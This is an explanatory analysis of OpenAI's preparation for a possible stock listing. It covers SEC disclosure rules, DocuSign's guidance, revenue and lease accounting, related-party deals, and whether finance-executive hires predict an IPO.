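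There are options in between, and Gaylor used one at DocuSign. In January 2021 the company borrowed $690 million for three years at no interest. In exchange, the lenders could convert their loans into shares at about $420 each, 60% above the market price of around $263. If they had converted, DocuSign would in effect have sold shares at that premium. The price never reached $420, so the company had to repay the loans in cash. Even after paying banks for a hedge to limit the number of new shares it might have to issue, DocuSign had borrowed very cheaply.

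The terms of private rounds can also affect a later IPO, as they did at Square when Friar was its finance chief. Some investors had paid $15.46 a share in 2014, with a guaranteed gain of at least 20% when the company went public. Square then priced its IPO at $9 and had to give those investors about 10.3 million extra shares, worth roughly $93 million, which diluted its other shareholders. OpenAI would have to disclose any similar guarantees in its S-1. Even without them, a private round at $830 billion would make a listing at $700 billion look like a failure, though $700 billion would be well above the company's value in its last completed share sale. Gaylor therefore has a reason not to push for the highest possible private price.

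### What a company may say before it lists

Investor relations is simpler at a private company like OpenAI, which can show its forecasts to a few dozen large investors under confidentiality agreements and answer their questions one at a time. Preparing for a listing requires more formal habits, and companies differ a lot in how early they start. Twitter hired Erdmann in February 2011, more than two and a half years before its IPO, according to IR Impact's *Six cool things about Twitter's IR* (2013), which called this an "incredibly long lead time". Twitter hired a second investor relations officer only weeks before the listing. OpenAI appointed Gaylor about nine to eleven months before the fourth-quarter listing date that the Journal reported.

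The Securities Act forbids a company from offering shares to the general public before it has publicly filed a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so a glowing interview can count as one if it raises interest in the shares, even without mentioning them. Lawyers call making an offer too early gun-jumping, and they usually advise executives to say less than they'd like once the company starts work on an IPO.

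A company can still publish the kind of factual business news it already gives its customers, and it can announce a planned IPO in a short notice that doesn't name the banks. The SEC also generally won't treat a remark as an offer if the company made it more than 30 days before the public filing and didn't refer to a share sale. Friar's comment on television in January, that an IPO was "a question of when", did refer to one, so that exception doesn't cover it. The SEC would be unlikely to object to a comment so vague and so early, but it would have been riskier close to a filing.

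The SEC can respond by delaying a company's IPO. Salesforce, a business software company, delayed its IPO in 2004 after the New York Times published an article for which its chief executive had given a reporter unusual access. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before that company's IPO the same year. Google had to include the interview in its prospectus and warn that, if a court found a violation, buyers might be able to make it buy back their shares at the original price for up to a year. OpenAI's executives often post and give interviews, so enforcing these limits could be an unpopular part of Gaylor's job.

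The rules for large investors are looser. Since 2019 any company has been able to "test the waters" by meeting big institutions privately, before or after it files, to ask whether they'd be interested in investing. The largest category of eligible investors generally consists of institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities, and a fund like Ontario Teachers' qualifies. The company can present its business and ask what would worry them. It doesn't have to file its slides, but SEC staff can ask to see them, and they may not contradict the registration statement.

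These meetings help a company decide which numbers to emphasize. OpenAI might learn, for example, that investors care less about how many weekly users it has than about how much computing each paying customer uses. Companies tend to keep publishing the figures they choose, because investors get suspicious when one is dropped.

US companies usually leave forecasts out of the S-1. A 1995 law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if they include suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover IPOs. Instead, the company briefs research analysts at the banks selling the shares, and the analysts make their own forecasts and discuss them with the banks' large clients.

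Facebook's IPO showed the problem with this arrangement. On 9 May 2012, during its road show, Facebook amended its S-1 to warn that its number of users was growing faster than its advertising, because more of them were using phones. Its treasurer then called the analysts with more specific guidance, and several of them cut their forecasts. Large investors heard about the cuts, but most small investors didn't. Massachusetts fined Morgan Stanley $5 million because one of its senior bankers had helped script the calls, and the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. Gaylor worked on the IPO, but press reports said the senior banker was her colleague who led the deal.

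### Telling everyone at once

Once a company is listed, it must follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 to stop companies from tipping off favored analysts and shareholders. If a senior executive or an investor relations officer deliberately gives one of them important private information, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must do so promptly, generally within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later. The company can still share such information with its lawyers and banks, or with anyone who agrees to keep it confidential.

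Gaylor could explain to a fund manager how OpenAI's published revenue breaks down, but she couldn't hint that the current quarter was going badly. Companies often want to give that hint. In 2016 AT&T found that its phone sales were weak and its quarterly revenue would be lower than analysts expected. According to the SEC, its investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms, one by one, and used private figures to persuade them to lower their forecasts so that AT&T wouldn't miss them. AT&T disputed the charges but agreed in 2022 to pay $6.25 million to settle them, without admitting or denying them.

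Social media makes the rule harder to follow. In 2012 the chief executive of Netflix announced a viewing record on his personal Facebook page, and the SEC investigated whether that counted as telling everyone. In April 2013 it decided not to bring a case and said companies could use social media if they first told investors which accounts to watch. Twitter's S-1 later that year listed three accounts, including one belonging to its chief executive, Dick Costolo. OpenAI would need a similar list, and Sam Altman would have to be careful about posting business results from any account that wasn't on it.

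OpenAI has said its finance team uses customized versions of ChatGPT for investor relations. These could help find past statements and draft answers. But if a tool can also access private forecasts, someone has to make sure those forecasts don't end up in an answer to a shareholder.

### Guidance, and DocuSign's bad day

Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results, usually for the next quarter or year. No rule requires it. Companies give it because analysts will make forecasts anyway, and those forecasts may be unrealistic without guidance. The drawback is that investors then judge the company against its own forecast as well as last year's results.

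In June 2021, *DocuSign’s CFO sees ‘green field opportunity’* (Estrada, 2021) reported that DocuSign's quarterly revenue had grown by 58% in a year. Its net retention rate was a record 125%, meaning that existing customers were together spending 25% more than a year earlier. Gaylor told Estrada that people who switch from paper to electronic signatures "don't move back".

On 2 December 2021 DocuSign reported another quarter of fast growth, with revenue up 42%. But its billings, roughly the amount it had invoiced customers, were $565 million, below the $585 million to $597 million it had forecast in September. Its guidance for the next quarter was also disappointing:

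| Next quarter | DocuSign's guidance | What analysts had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $557–563 million | About $574 million |
| Billings | $647–659 million | About $705 million |

The midpoint of the revenue range was only about 2% below analysts' expectations, and the midpoint of the billings range was about 7% below. The next day the shares fell from $233.82 to $135.09, reducing the company's market value by nearly $20 billion.

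Such a large fall makes more sense if investors were thinking beyond that quarter. Billings tend to predict revenue, because customers pay in advance for service they'll receive later. The guidance implied that billings would grow by a little over 20%, compared with 46% in the same quarter a year earlier. If growth was slowing that quickly, the company's profits many years ahead would be much smaller, and most of the share price depended on those profits. Gaylor had been right that customers wouldn't go back to paper, but they were no longer increasing their purchases as quickly.

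The guidance also turned out to be too low. DocuSign's revenue for the quarter was $581 million, more than analysts had expected before the shares fell. Billings were $670 million, above the company's range but short of the analysts' original figure. The shares didn't recover, and they dropped again in March 2022 because DocuSign forecast slower growth for the following year. More cautious forecasts earlier in 2021 might have made the December fall smaller, but they couldn't have prevented the slowdown.

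OpenAI would be at least as exposed to this problem, since its revenue has been growing much faster than DocuSign's and is harder to predict. It could refuse to forecast quarterly revenue, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, does. But Alphabet makes large profits and has a long public record for analysts to work from. OpenAI would have neither, so investors would probably press Gaylor to forecast at least how much cash the company would spend.

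## Which accounting problems did OpenAI face on the way to a listing?

OpenAI had to decide what counted as revenue before it could give public investors a revenue forecast. It also had to decide which of its computing contracts were leases, what to disclose about suppliers that owned its shares, and how to present its accounts after it changed its legal form in October 2025.

Most public information about how OpenAI has handled these problems comes from leaked accounts and investor presentations. OpenAI's S-1 is likely to appear sometime in 2027, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). No report attributes any of these accounting choices to Dale.

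### Gross or net revenue

When a business uses an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, either company could plausibly be the seller, because Microsoft bills the customer and runs the model on its servers, but OpenAI built it. The US accounting standard, FASB's *Revenue from Contracts with Customers*, defines the seller, or "principal", as the company that controls the service before the customer receives it. As with Block's bitcoin sales, the principal records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its fee.

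The standard gives three signs that a company controls a service: it is mainly responsible for providing the service, it risks a loss if nobody buys it, and it is free to set the price. These signs leave room for judgment. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

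OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales and counted only its own 20% share as revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells its Claude models. It records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost.

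Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $80. The AI company reports $100 in revenue and an $80 expense under the gross method, or $20 in revenue under the net method. It has $20 left either way. But an investor who values AI companies at 20 times their revenue would value the same business at $2,000 under the gross method or $400 under the net method.

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, accused Anthropic in a memo of reporting an "inflated" revenue figure, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI put the overstatement at about $8 billion out of $30 billion. But a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%.

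Anthropic's S-1 makes the lower estimate more believable. A little over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three cloud companies, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). If the proportion was similar in April, Dresser's number would require those companies to keep more than 60% of each sale. The lower estimate implies that they keep about 15% to 25%, which sounds more like a sales commission. OpenAI may have had its own deal in mind, under which Microsoft kept 80%.

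OpenAI has also given investors a gross figure. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion under OpenAI's usual method. Mills's sources described the higher figure as an attempt to "gross up" revenue for comparison with Anthropic. Dong Jing (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gave a somewhat different explanation, summarizing a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was at $50 billion and expected to approach $70 billion by the end of the year.

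Both explanations could be true, but $20 billion is a surprisingly large adjustment. Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), an article based on audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% cut, the underlying sales were about $1.5 billion. Counting those sales in full would have raised OpenAI's 2025 revenue by about 9%, much less than the 40% increase from $50 billion to $70 billion.

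The arrangement with Microsoft changed in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would stop paying it a revenue share and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the share was on OpenAI products that Microsoft resells. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which partner sales it still reports net, or which ones made up the extra $20 billion. Its S-1 would have to describe the policy, and its letters to the SEC may include the reasoning.

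OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and will do so until 2030, up to a fixed total. It reports revenue before subtracting this payment.

### Annualized revenue and audited revenue

The $50 billion and $70 billion figures are annualized, or "run-rate", revenue. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder. Anthropic uses a similar method but multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12.

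Under accounting rules, a company records revenue as it provides the service. For example, if a customer pays $240 on 1 December for a year's subscription, the company records $20 that year and $220 the next.

OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, Zitron reported, well below the annualized figure of more than $20 billion that Friar had published. Both figures can be right, because annualized revenue that rose in a straight line from $6 billion to $20 billion during the year would average $13 billion. Anthropic's gap was proportionally wider, with 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion and an announced annualized figure above $9 billion, according to Dong.

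Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University whom Dong quotes, accepts either gross or net reporting if a company is consistent, but thinks investors pay too much attention to annualized revenue. OpenAI could still include annualized revenue in an S-1 as an extra measure, but its audited statements would have to report revenue calculated under accounting rules.

### Computing contracts and the "light" balance sheet

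OpenAI has promised to spend many times its annual revenue on computing power. How much of that appears on its balance sheet as a liability depends on whether the contracts are leases.

A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of a particular asset for a period of time, meaning that the customer gets nearly all the economic benefit of the asset's use and can direct that use. Controlling what the asset produces is no longer enough, according to Deloitte's *Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset*. If OpenAI rents a specific hall of chips, uses all of it and decides what runs there, the contract may well be a lease. If the supplier can provide the capacity from any suitable machines in any of its data centers, the contract is for a service.

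A company records a lease at its commencement, when the supplier makes the asset available, and values it at the present value of the payments, as Microsoft explains in *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, part of its annual report. Until then, the company only discloses the commitment. The largest cloud companies will wait two or three years to take control of some of the data centers they have agreed to lease, according to Moody's Ratings (2026).

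The table shows an illustrative contract costing $10 billion a year for five years, paid at the end of each year, with an interest rate of 8%. The lease shown is a finance lease, the kind most like buying the asset with a loan.

| | Service | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|
| Liability at the start | None | $39.9 billion |
| Operating expense, first year | $10 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Interest, first year | None | $3.2 billion |
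| Cash paid, first year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total expense over five years | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The finance lease makes the company look more indebted, but it also reduces the operating loss, because interest isn't an operating expense. With an operating lease, the company would record the same initial liability but count the full $10 billion a year as an operating expense.

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt, less than $750 million of lease liabilities and around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from The Information's review of the company's financial statements. OpenAI spent $46 million on capital expenditures that quarter, less than Salesforce, which sells only software.

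The lease liabilities were therefore about 0.1% of the purchase commitments. Dina calls the balance sheet "suspiciously clean", but these figures don't show that OpenAI broke any rule. A company would have few lease liabilities if it bought most of its computing as a service, or if its leased sites were still under construction. SEC staff would probably ask which explanation applies to each large contract, especially those for data centers that a partner is building mainly for OpenAI. If a tenth of the $665 billion turned out to be leases, OpenAI would eventually have to record tens of billions of dollars in liabilities.

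Suppliers carry much of the borrowing and leasing instead. Oracle, for example, had $260 billion of additional data center lease commitments that were not yet on its balance sheet, according to Hudson Labs.

There are several published totals for OpenAI's computing plans, and they measure different things:

- Business Today's *Why OpenAI IPO may not happen in 2026* (2026) reported a pledge of more than $600 billion for cloud servers over five years.
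- OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030 in February 2026, but a presentation it prepared in July had about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.
- PitchBook (2026) counted about $1.2 trillion of infrastructure obligations across OpenAI's suppliers.

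A spending target isn't a liability or even a commitment, and some signed contracts are easier to leave than their headline value suggests. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's contracts for computing from SpaceX have a 90-day notice period. In its S-1, OpenAI would have to describe the material amounts of cash it needs for its existing contracts. That should show how much it must pay, and when, much better than any of these totals do.

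The lease question will also complicate comparisons with Anthropic, which used to buy most of its computing as a service but now increasingly leases equipment. Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's S-1 includes $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic could therefore look much more indebted than OpenAI even if the two use similar amounts of computing.

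### Suppliers and customers that own shares

Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI's business after the October 2025 reorganization, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). It is also OpenAI's largest known supplier. Zitron reported that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for providing its products.

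Some of OpenAI's revenue also came from shareholders. SoftBank paid it $867 million that year, and Microsoft paid $303 million. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *OpenAI, adding it up* that these payments made up about 9% of revenue.

Deals like these are legal, but investors need to know about them because the price may not be what unrelated parties would have agreed on. US accounting rules require a company to describe material transactions with "related parties" and give the amounts. Related parties include anyone who holds more than 10% of the votes or can otherwise significantly influence the company. The SEC also requires an S-1 to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer or a holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares has a material interest.

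Microsoft clearly qualifies, but it is less certain whether some other investors do. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI alongside a cloud computing deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, that investment would buy about 6% of the company, above the SEC's threshold but below the accounting one. If the shares had no votes, Amazon might not meet either threshold. Anthropic, for example, has a class of non-voting stock held mainly by its business partners, according to its *Form S-1* (2026).

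*GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, uses the term "circular capital" for arrangements such as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which leases Nvidia's chips. The accounting depends on whether the shares and the chips are each fairly priced. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares worth $8 billion, and OpenAI agrees to buy $10 billion of chips. The extra $2 billion is in effect a discount on the chips, so OpenAI should record them at $8 billion.

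Suppliers can also offer customers their own shares. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended on how many AMD chips OpenAI deployed and on AMD's share price. OpenAI would normally subtract the value of that right from the cost of the chips, but it hasn't published how it accounts for it. Similarly, if OpenAI gave a customer discounted shares to win an order, it would have to subtract the value of the discount from its revenue.

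The SEC also requires companies to file the contracts their business substantially depends on, but lets them redact some sensitive terms. By early November 2026, Anthropic hadn't filed its computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft or disclosed how much it pays each of them, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. They want the SEC to ask for more disclosure, partly because other AI companies will treat Anthropic's filing as a precedent. OpenAI would find it harder to leave out what it pays Microsoft, because Microsoft's stake makes it a related party.

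### A company that changed its form

Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the corporation because it can appoint the board. A public benefit corporation follows the same accounting rules as any other company, so OpenAI's accounting complications come mostly from what investors and employees held before the change.

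Some investors had interests that could convert into shares. When OpenAI's valuation rose, the value of what it owed them rose too, and it had to record the increase as a loss. If an investor paid $1 billion for such an interest and the company's value then tripled, the company would record a $2 billion loss, even though it had paid out no money and its business had gone well.

In 2025, these changes and changes in the value of warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) cost OpenAI $41.55 billion on paper, about twice its operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron attributes the charge to the conversion, but similar charges continued afterward. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a net loss of more than $21.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $12.4 billion from revaluing investors' rights.

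The 2025 accounts also have two totals for the net loss. The whole group lost $60.35 billion, but OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of this to "noncontrolling" interests, leaving $38.53 billion for the company itself. A parent company generally includes all of a subsidiary's costs in its accounts, then divides the profit or loss between itself and the subsidiary's outside owners. This doesn't remove the costs, although Zitron described OpenAI's assignment that way and found it unclear what it meant. Before the reorganization, OpenAI's investors held their stakes below the nonprofit, so some division of this kind is unsurprising. But the formula for dividing the loss isn't public, and an S-1 would probably have to explain it.

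The loss attributable to OpenAI rose almost eightfold from 2024 to 2025, as in Zitron's headline, but the operating loss rose about 2.4-fold, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. The operating loss is a better guide to how the business was doing.

Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it is a cost to the other shareholders. A company generally values the shares when it grants them and spreads the expense over the period in which employees earn them. OpenAI's expense for share awards was more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 40% of its revenue. Because OpenAI recorded this expense while it was private, at least some of its awards evidently don't depend on an IPO. Others might, in which case OpenAI would have to record a large expense all at once when it listed.

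A private company also has to estimate what its shares are worth, and SEC staff often question estimates made shortly before an IPO. If OpenAI granted 10 million shares at an estimated $300 each and later accepted that they had been worth $350, it would have to add $500 million to its expenses. Older awards create another problem because many employees held rights to part of future profits instead of ordinary shares. If the shares they received in exchange were worth more than those rights, the difference is an additional expense.

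OpenAI will also have to report earnings per share for years in which most of its investors had no ordinary shares. Companies that change their legal form before an IPO sometimes report the figure only for the period after the change, or add a hypothetical figure that treats the new shares as if they had existed earlier. The number of shares could also increase, because the foundation has a warrant for more if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether that warrant is part of the liability it revalued in 2025.

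## Do finance hires like these predict a stock market listing?

Hires like Dale and Gaylor make an IPO somewhat more likely, but they are very weak evidence of when it would happen. OpenAI's accounting problems were large enough to need experienced people even if the company planned to stay private for years.

Much of the press coverage in January 2026 assumed a closer connection between such hires and a listing. Reporters seem to have reasoned that a private company has little use for people who know the SEC's rules, so it hires them when it plans to list soon. Nolan stated this connection outright, while The Decoder mentioned the hires next to the planned IPO and left readers to infer it.

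### Nine finance hires at eight technology companies

The table shows some well-known hires and when their companies listed. Most are finance chiefs, because private companies rarely publicize hiring an accounting chief.

| Company | Hire | Date of hire | Listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Nelson Chai, finance chief | August 2018 | May 2019 | 9 months |
| Pivotal | Cynthia Gaylor, finance chief | May 2016 | April 2018 | 1 year 11 months |
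| Airbnb | Dave Stephenson, finance chief | November 2018 | December 2020 | 2 years 1 month |
| Twitter | Nils Erdmann, investor relations | February 2011 | November 2013 | 2 years 9 months |
| Lyft | Brian Roberts, finance chief | November 2014 | March 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Airbnb | Laurence Tosi, finance chief | July 2015 | December 2020 | 5 years 5 months |
| WeWork | Artie Minson, president and operating chief, later finance chief | June 2015 | October 2021, by merger | 6 years 4 months |
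| Stripe | Dhivya Suryadevara, finance chief | August 2020 | Still private in January 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Anthropic | Krishna Rao, finance chief | May 2024 | Filed by June 2026, not listed by mid-November | About 2 years to the filing |

Only Uber listed within a year of the hire, and its listing was predictable without it. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said in 2017 that the company was aiming for an IPO in 2019. Uber had also gone more than three years without a chief financial officer, so it had to fill the job before it could list.

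Airbnb appears twice because its two hires had different results. Tosi had been finance chief at Blackstone, a listed investment company, and that kind of background makes people expect an IPO. He left in February 2018, when Airbnb said it would not go public that year, and the company listed almost three years later with Stephenson as finance chief.

Stripe, a payments company, hired Suryadevara from General Motors, one of the largest listed companies in the US. She left about three years later, when Stripe was still private. The company had done much of what an IPO does in other ways, including arranging for investors to buy shares from its employees.

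WeWork, which rents out office space, hired Minson from Time Warner Cable, where he had been finance chief. It later tried to list, but withdrew its IPO in September 2019 after investors objected to its losses and its founder's control of the company. WeWork went public two years later, after Minson had left, by merging with a company that was already listed.

These cases can't give a reliable success rate because they aren't a representative sample. The companies are famous, and some are included for contrast. Companies that hired a finance chief and then stayed private are also harder to research, since they never had to publish an S-1 with their executives' biographies. The table shows only that very different gaps are possible.

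### What research finds about finance hires before IPOs

Larger studies give a better idea of the usual gap between hiring a finance chief and going public. *Do CFO career concerns matter?* (Gounopoulos, Loukopoulos and colleagues, 2024) covers the finance chiefs of 1,215 US companies that went public between 2000 and 2017. On average, they had held the job for 2.46 years at the time of the IPO, but this varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.62 years.

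Studies of technology companies found similar gaps. *IPO on the Horizon?*, by the investment firm ICONIQ, covers 72 venture-funded software companies that listed between 2015 and 2021. The median company hired its finance chief 27 months before the IPO. One finance chief had joined as the fourteenth employee and stayed for more than eight years, before and after the listing. Another company filed for its IPO a week after hiring its finance chief and listed a month later.

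*Time is Money* (Holm, McNeal and Hoffman, 2014) looked at 39 technology companies that went public in 2013 and the first half of 2014. At the time of the IPO, 15 of the finance chiefs had been there for less than 18 months, 11 for between 18 months and three years, and 13 for longer. With tenures spread this evenly, it would be hard to predict a listing date from when a finance chief joined.

However, OpenAI's chief financial officer was Friar, whose appointment it had announced in June 2024. Adding ICONIQ's 27 months to that date gives September 2026, and adding the 2.46-year average gives late November. If these averages could predict listing dates, they would have suggested late 2026 even before Dale and Gaylor arrived. Given the spread, though, that match is probably a coincidence.

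There is less evidence on chief accounting officers. In *The Art of Timing*, Faralli and Finamore (2024) studied 101 of the largest US IPOs of 2021 for Russell Reynolds Associates, an executive recruiting firm. The accounting officers who joined before the IPO did so an average of two years ahead. If OpenAI matched that average, counting from the end of Dale's time at Block, it would go public in early 2028. Few of these officers had worked on an IPO before, so Dale's apparent lack of that experience is normal.

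Faralli and Finamore also found that 87% of the companies hired a head of investor relations before the IPO or shortly after it. Companies were less likely to fill this job than the accounting job before listing. Gaylor's appointment is therefore probably a stronger sign than Dale's, although investor relations was only part of her role.

Most companies also replace their first finance chief before an IPO, and the one who takes the company public is on average the second, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Beyond the Founding Team*. Recruiters and investors have reasons to encourage early hiring, but their figures are close to the academic study's.

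All of these studies cover only companies that listed, and examine whom they hired beforehand. They can show that companies about to list usually have an experienced finance team, but predicting an IPO from a hire also requires knowing how often companies make such hires and then don't list.

*Going Public and the Internal Organization of the Firm* (Bias, Lochner and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to answering this because it compares 325 companies that listed in Germany between 1984 and 2015 with similar companies that stayed private. It uses social security records to follow the workforce from before the IPO until two years after. Finance and accounting jobs started at about 5.5% of the workforce, and their share rose by about 2.5 percentage points more at the companies that listed than at those that stayed private, a relative increase of about 45%.

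The published version, Bias, Lochner and colleagues (2025), reports that companies reorganized mostly to prepare for the IPO, and that growth explains only part of the change. This supports the press's inference, because it means companies build up administration before they list, and faster than growth alone would require.

But the earlier version also found that, although companies recruited more people from other listed companies around the time of an IPO, most of that increase came afterward, possibly because such people prefer to work for a company that has already listed. This counts against the idea that such hires predict a listing. The companies were also much smaller than OpenAI, averaging several hundred employees, and the study measured whole departments rather than senior appointments.

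*The Role of High-Skilled Foreign Accounting Labor in Shaping U.S. Startup Outcomes* (Aobdia, Carnes and Munch, 2023) examined the timing more directly. It used 4,877 yearly observations of startups and their applications for H-1B visas, which US companies need for many skilled foreign hires. Startups applied for more accountants in the year before an IPO, but not two or three years before. Applications for other workers showed no clear change.

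The government awards these visas by lottery when there are too many applications, which makes it possible to test whether accountants help a company list. Without a lottery, any link between hiring accountants and listing might exist only because successful companies are better at both. Among startups that sought accountants, those that won more of their applications were more likely to go public within three years. They were also more likely to raise private money or sell themselves to another company, so accountants seem to help with more than an IPO.

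The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The public data gave each company's total lottery wins, without showing whether the winners were accountants. The working paper's summary figures also conflict under its own definitions, with 12% of the observations leading to an acquisition but only 9% leading to either an acquisition or an IPO. And most of these visas were for ordinary staff, whose hiring may follow a different pattern from executive hiring.

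### Anthropic was hiring at the same time

Anthropic was also expanding its finance team in January 2026. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report names Andrew Zloto and Kevin Chang, a former Blackstone investor, but doesn't give their job titles. Chang's investing background would be useful for private fundraising as well as an IPO, so his hiring is hard to interpret without knowing his role.

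The Financial Times had already reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to work on a listing, and *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) covered the company's plans on 3 December. Hiring IPO lawyers is better evidence of such plans than hiring a finance executive, because a company can use a finance executive for many purposes but has little reason to pay lawyers to prepare an IPO it isn't considering.

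Anthropic hired its first finance chief, Krishna Rao, in May 2024. Reuters' *AI startup Anthropic hires Airbnb veteran Krishna Rao as first CFO* (2024) linked the appointment to Anthropic's plans to expand and compete with rivals. Anthropic said Rao had helped Airbnb raise more than $10 billion through its IPO and private financings. By 2 June 2026, investors were waiting for Anthropic's S-1, according to Fortune (2026). That gap of about two years is close to the usual one, but Anthropic also raised a lot of private money in between, and Rao's experience suited both private fundraising and an IPO.

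In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to file publicly as soon as the end of that month. Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring finance staff in the same month and filed within weeks of each other, but OpenAI later said it did not expect to be ready until 2027, which nobody could have predicted from the hires.

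### Other reasons to hire Dale and Gaylor

The best alternative explanation for the hires is OpenAI's private fundraising. In January it was seeking more than $100 billion, over three times what the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in the largest IPO up to then. Investors putting in tens of billions of dollars each would want reliable accounts, detailed forecasts and someone to answer their questions. Gaylor's responsibilities for capital strategy and investor relations fit private fundraising as well as they fit an IPO.

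OpenAI had started building its investor communications before January. By 12 December 2025, it was advertising for an investor relations lead in its communications team, at a salary of $275,000. The lead would work directly with the chief financial officer, prepare major financial announcements, and manage relationships with analysts and the financial press. OpenAI wanted at least ten years of senior communications experience, including work with fast-growing companies through "major funding, scale, or pre‑IPO phases".

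The advertisement shows that OpenAI was thinking about public investors, or at least wanted someone who had experience of thinking about them. But it listed funding and growth as alternatives to IPO experience, so it also fits the private explanation. The advertisement also suggests that Gaylor's appointment was part of work already under way, rather than a response to a decision in January. ICONIQ advises companies to allow at least six months to find a finance chief. If OpenAI's searches took that long, it began looking in the middle of 2025, and the hires reflect what it wanted then.

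Growth could explain Dale's appointment almost by itself. A company growing that fast, with suppliers that are also shareholders, needs a senior accountant whether or not it lists. The German study found that growth didn't fully explain the hiring before IPOs, but very few of its companies probably grew as fast as OpenAI.

Having many shareholders can also force a private company to report publicly. Under US law, a company with more than $10 million in assets must generally start filing public reports once a class of its shares is held by 2,000 investors, or by 500 who don't meet the tests for wealthy or professional investors. The limit used to be 500 holders in total, which put pressure on Facebook to list in 2012. OpenAI hasn't said how many shareholders it has. But the current rule excludes many shares that employees receive as pay, and it usually counts a fund as one holder, however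 many people have invested in it, so OpenAI probably faced less of this pressure than Facebook did.

Lenders might also have wanted better accounts. Loan agreements commonly require audited statements and regular evidence that the borrower is within agreed financial limits. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with banks in October 2024, but it had no debt at the end of March 2026, and there is no public evidence that its banks asked for new finance executives. Lenders to its suppliers also had an interest in whether OpenAI could pay its bills, but that is a less direct reason for the hires.

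Friar's history with Dale helps explain why OpenAI chose him. They worked together at Square from August 2016 until Friar left in late 2018, so she knew how he handled the accounts of a listed company. Friar might have picked him for reasons that had little to do with an IPO, which makes his background at a listed company weaker evidence of a coming IPO. Their history doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted a chief accounting officer in the first place.

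Most of these explanations are compatible with a planned listing. For example, OpenAI could have wanted Gaylor to raise private money in the spring and then prepare an IPO. But each explanation makes it more likely that OpenAI would have hired the same people even if it had no plans to list, so the hires are weaker evidence of a planned listing.

### How much should the hires change the odds?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30 out of 100 companies like OpenAI will list within a year. If 90% of those 30 make hires like these, that is 27 companies. If 50% of the other 70 do the same, that is 35. Of the 62 companies that make such hires, 27 will list, or about 44%. Knowing about the hires therefore raises the estimated chance of a listing from 30% to 44%, which is still less likely than not.

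The result depends heavily on the share of non-listing companies that also make such hires. If 20% of them do, the chance of a listing rises to 66%, but if 80% do, it rises to only 33%. The higher share seems more realistic for a company as large as OpenAI in the middle of an enormous private fundraising, though none of the studies measures it for companies of this kind.

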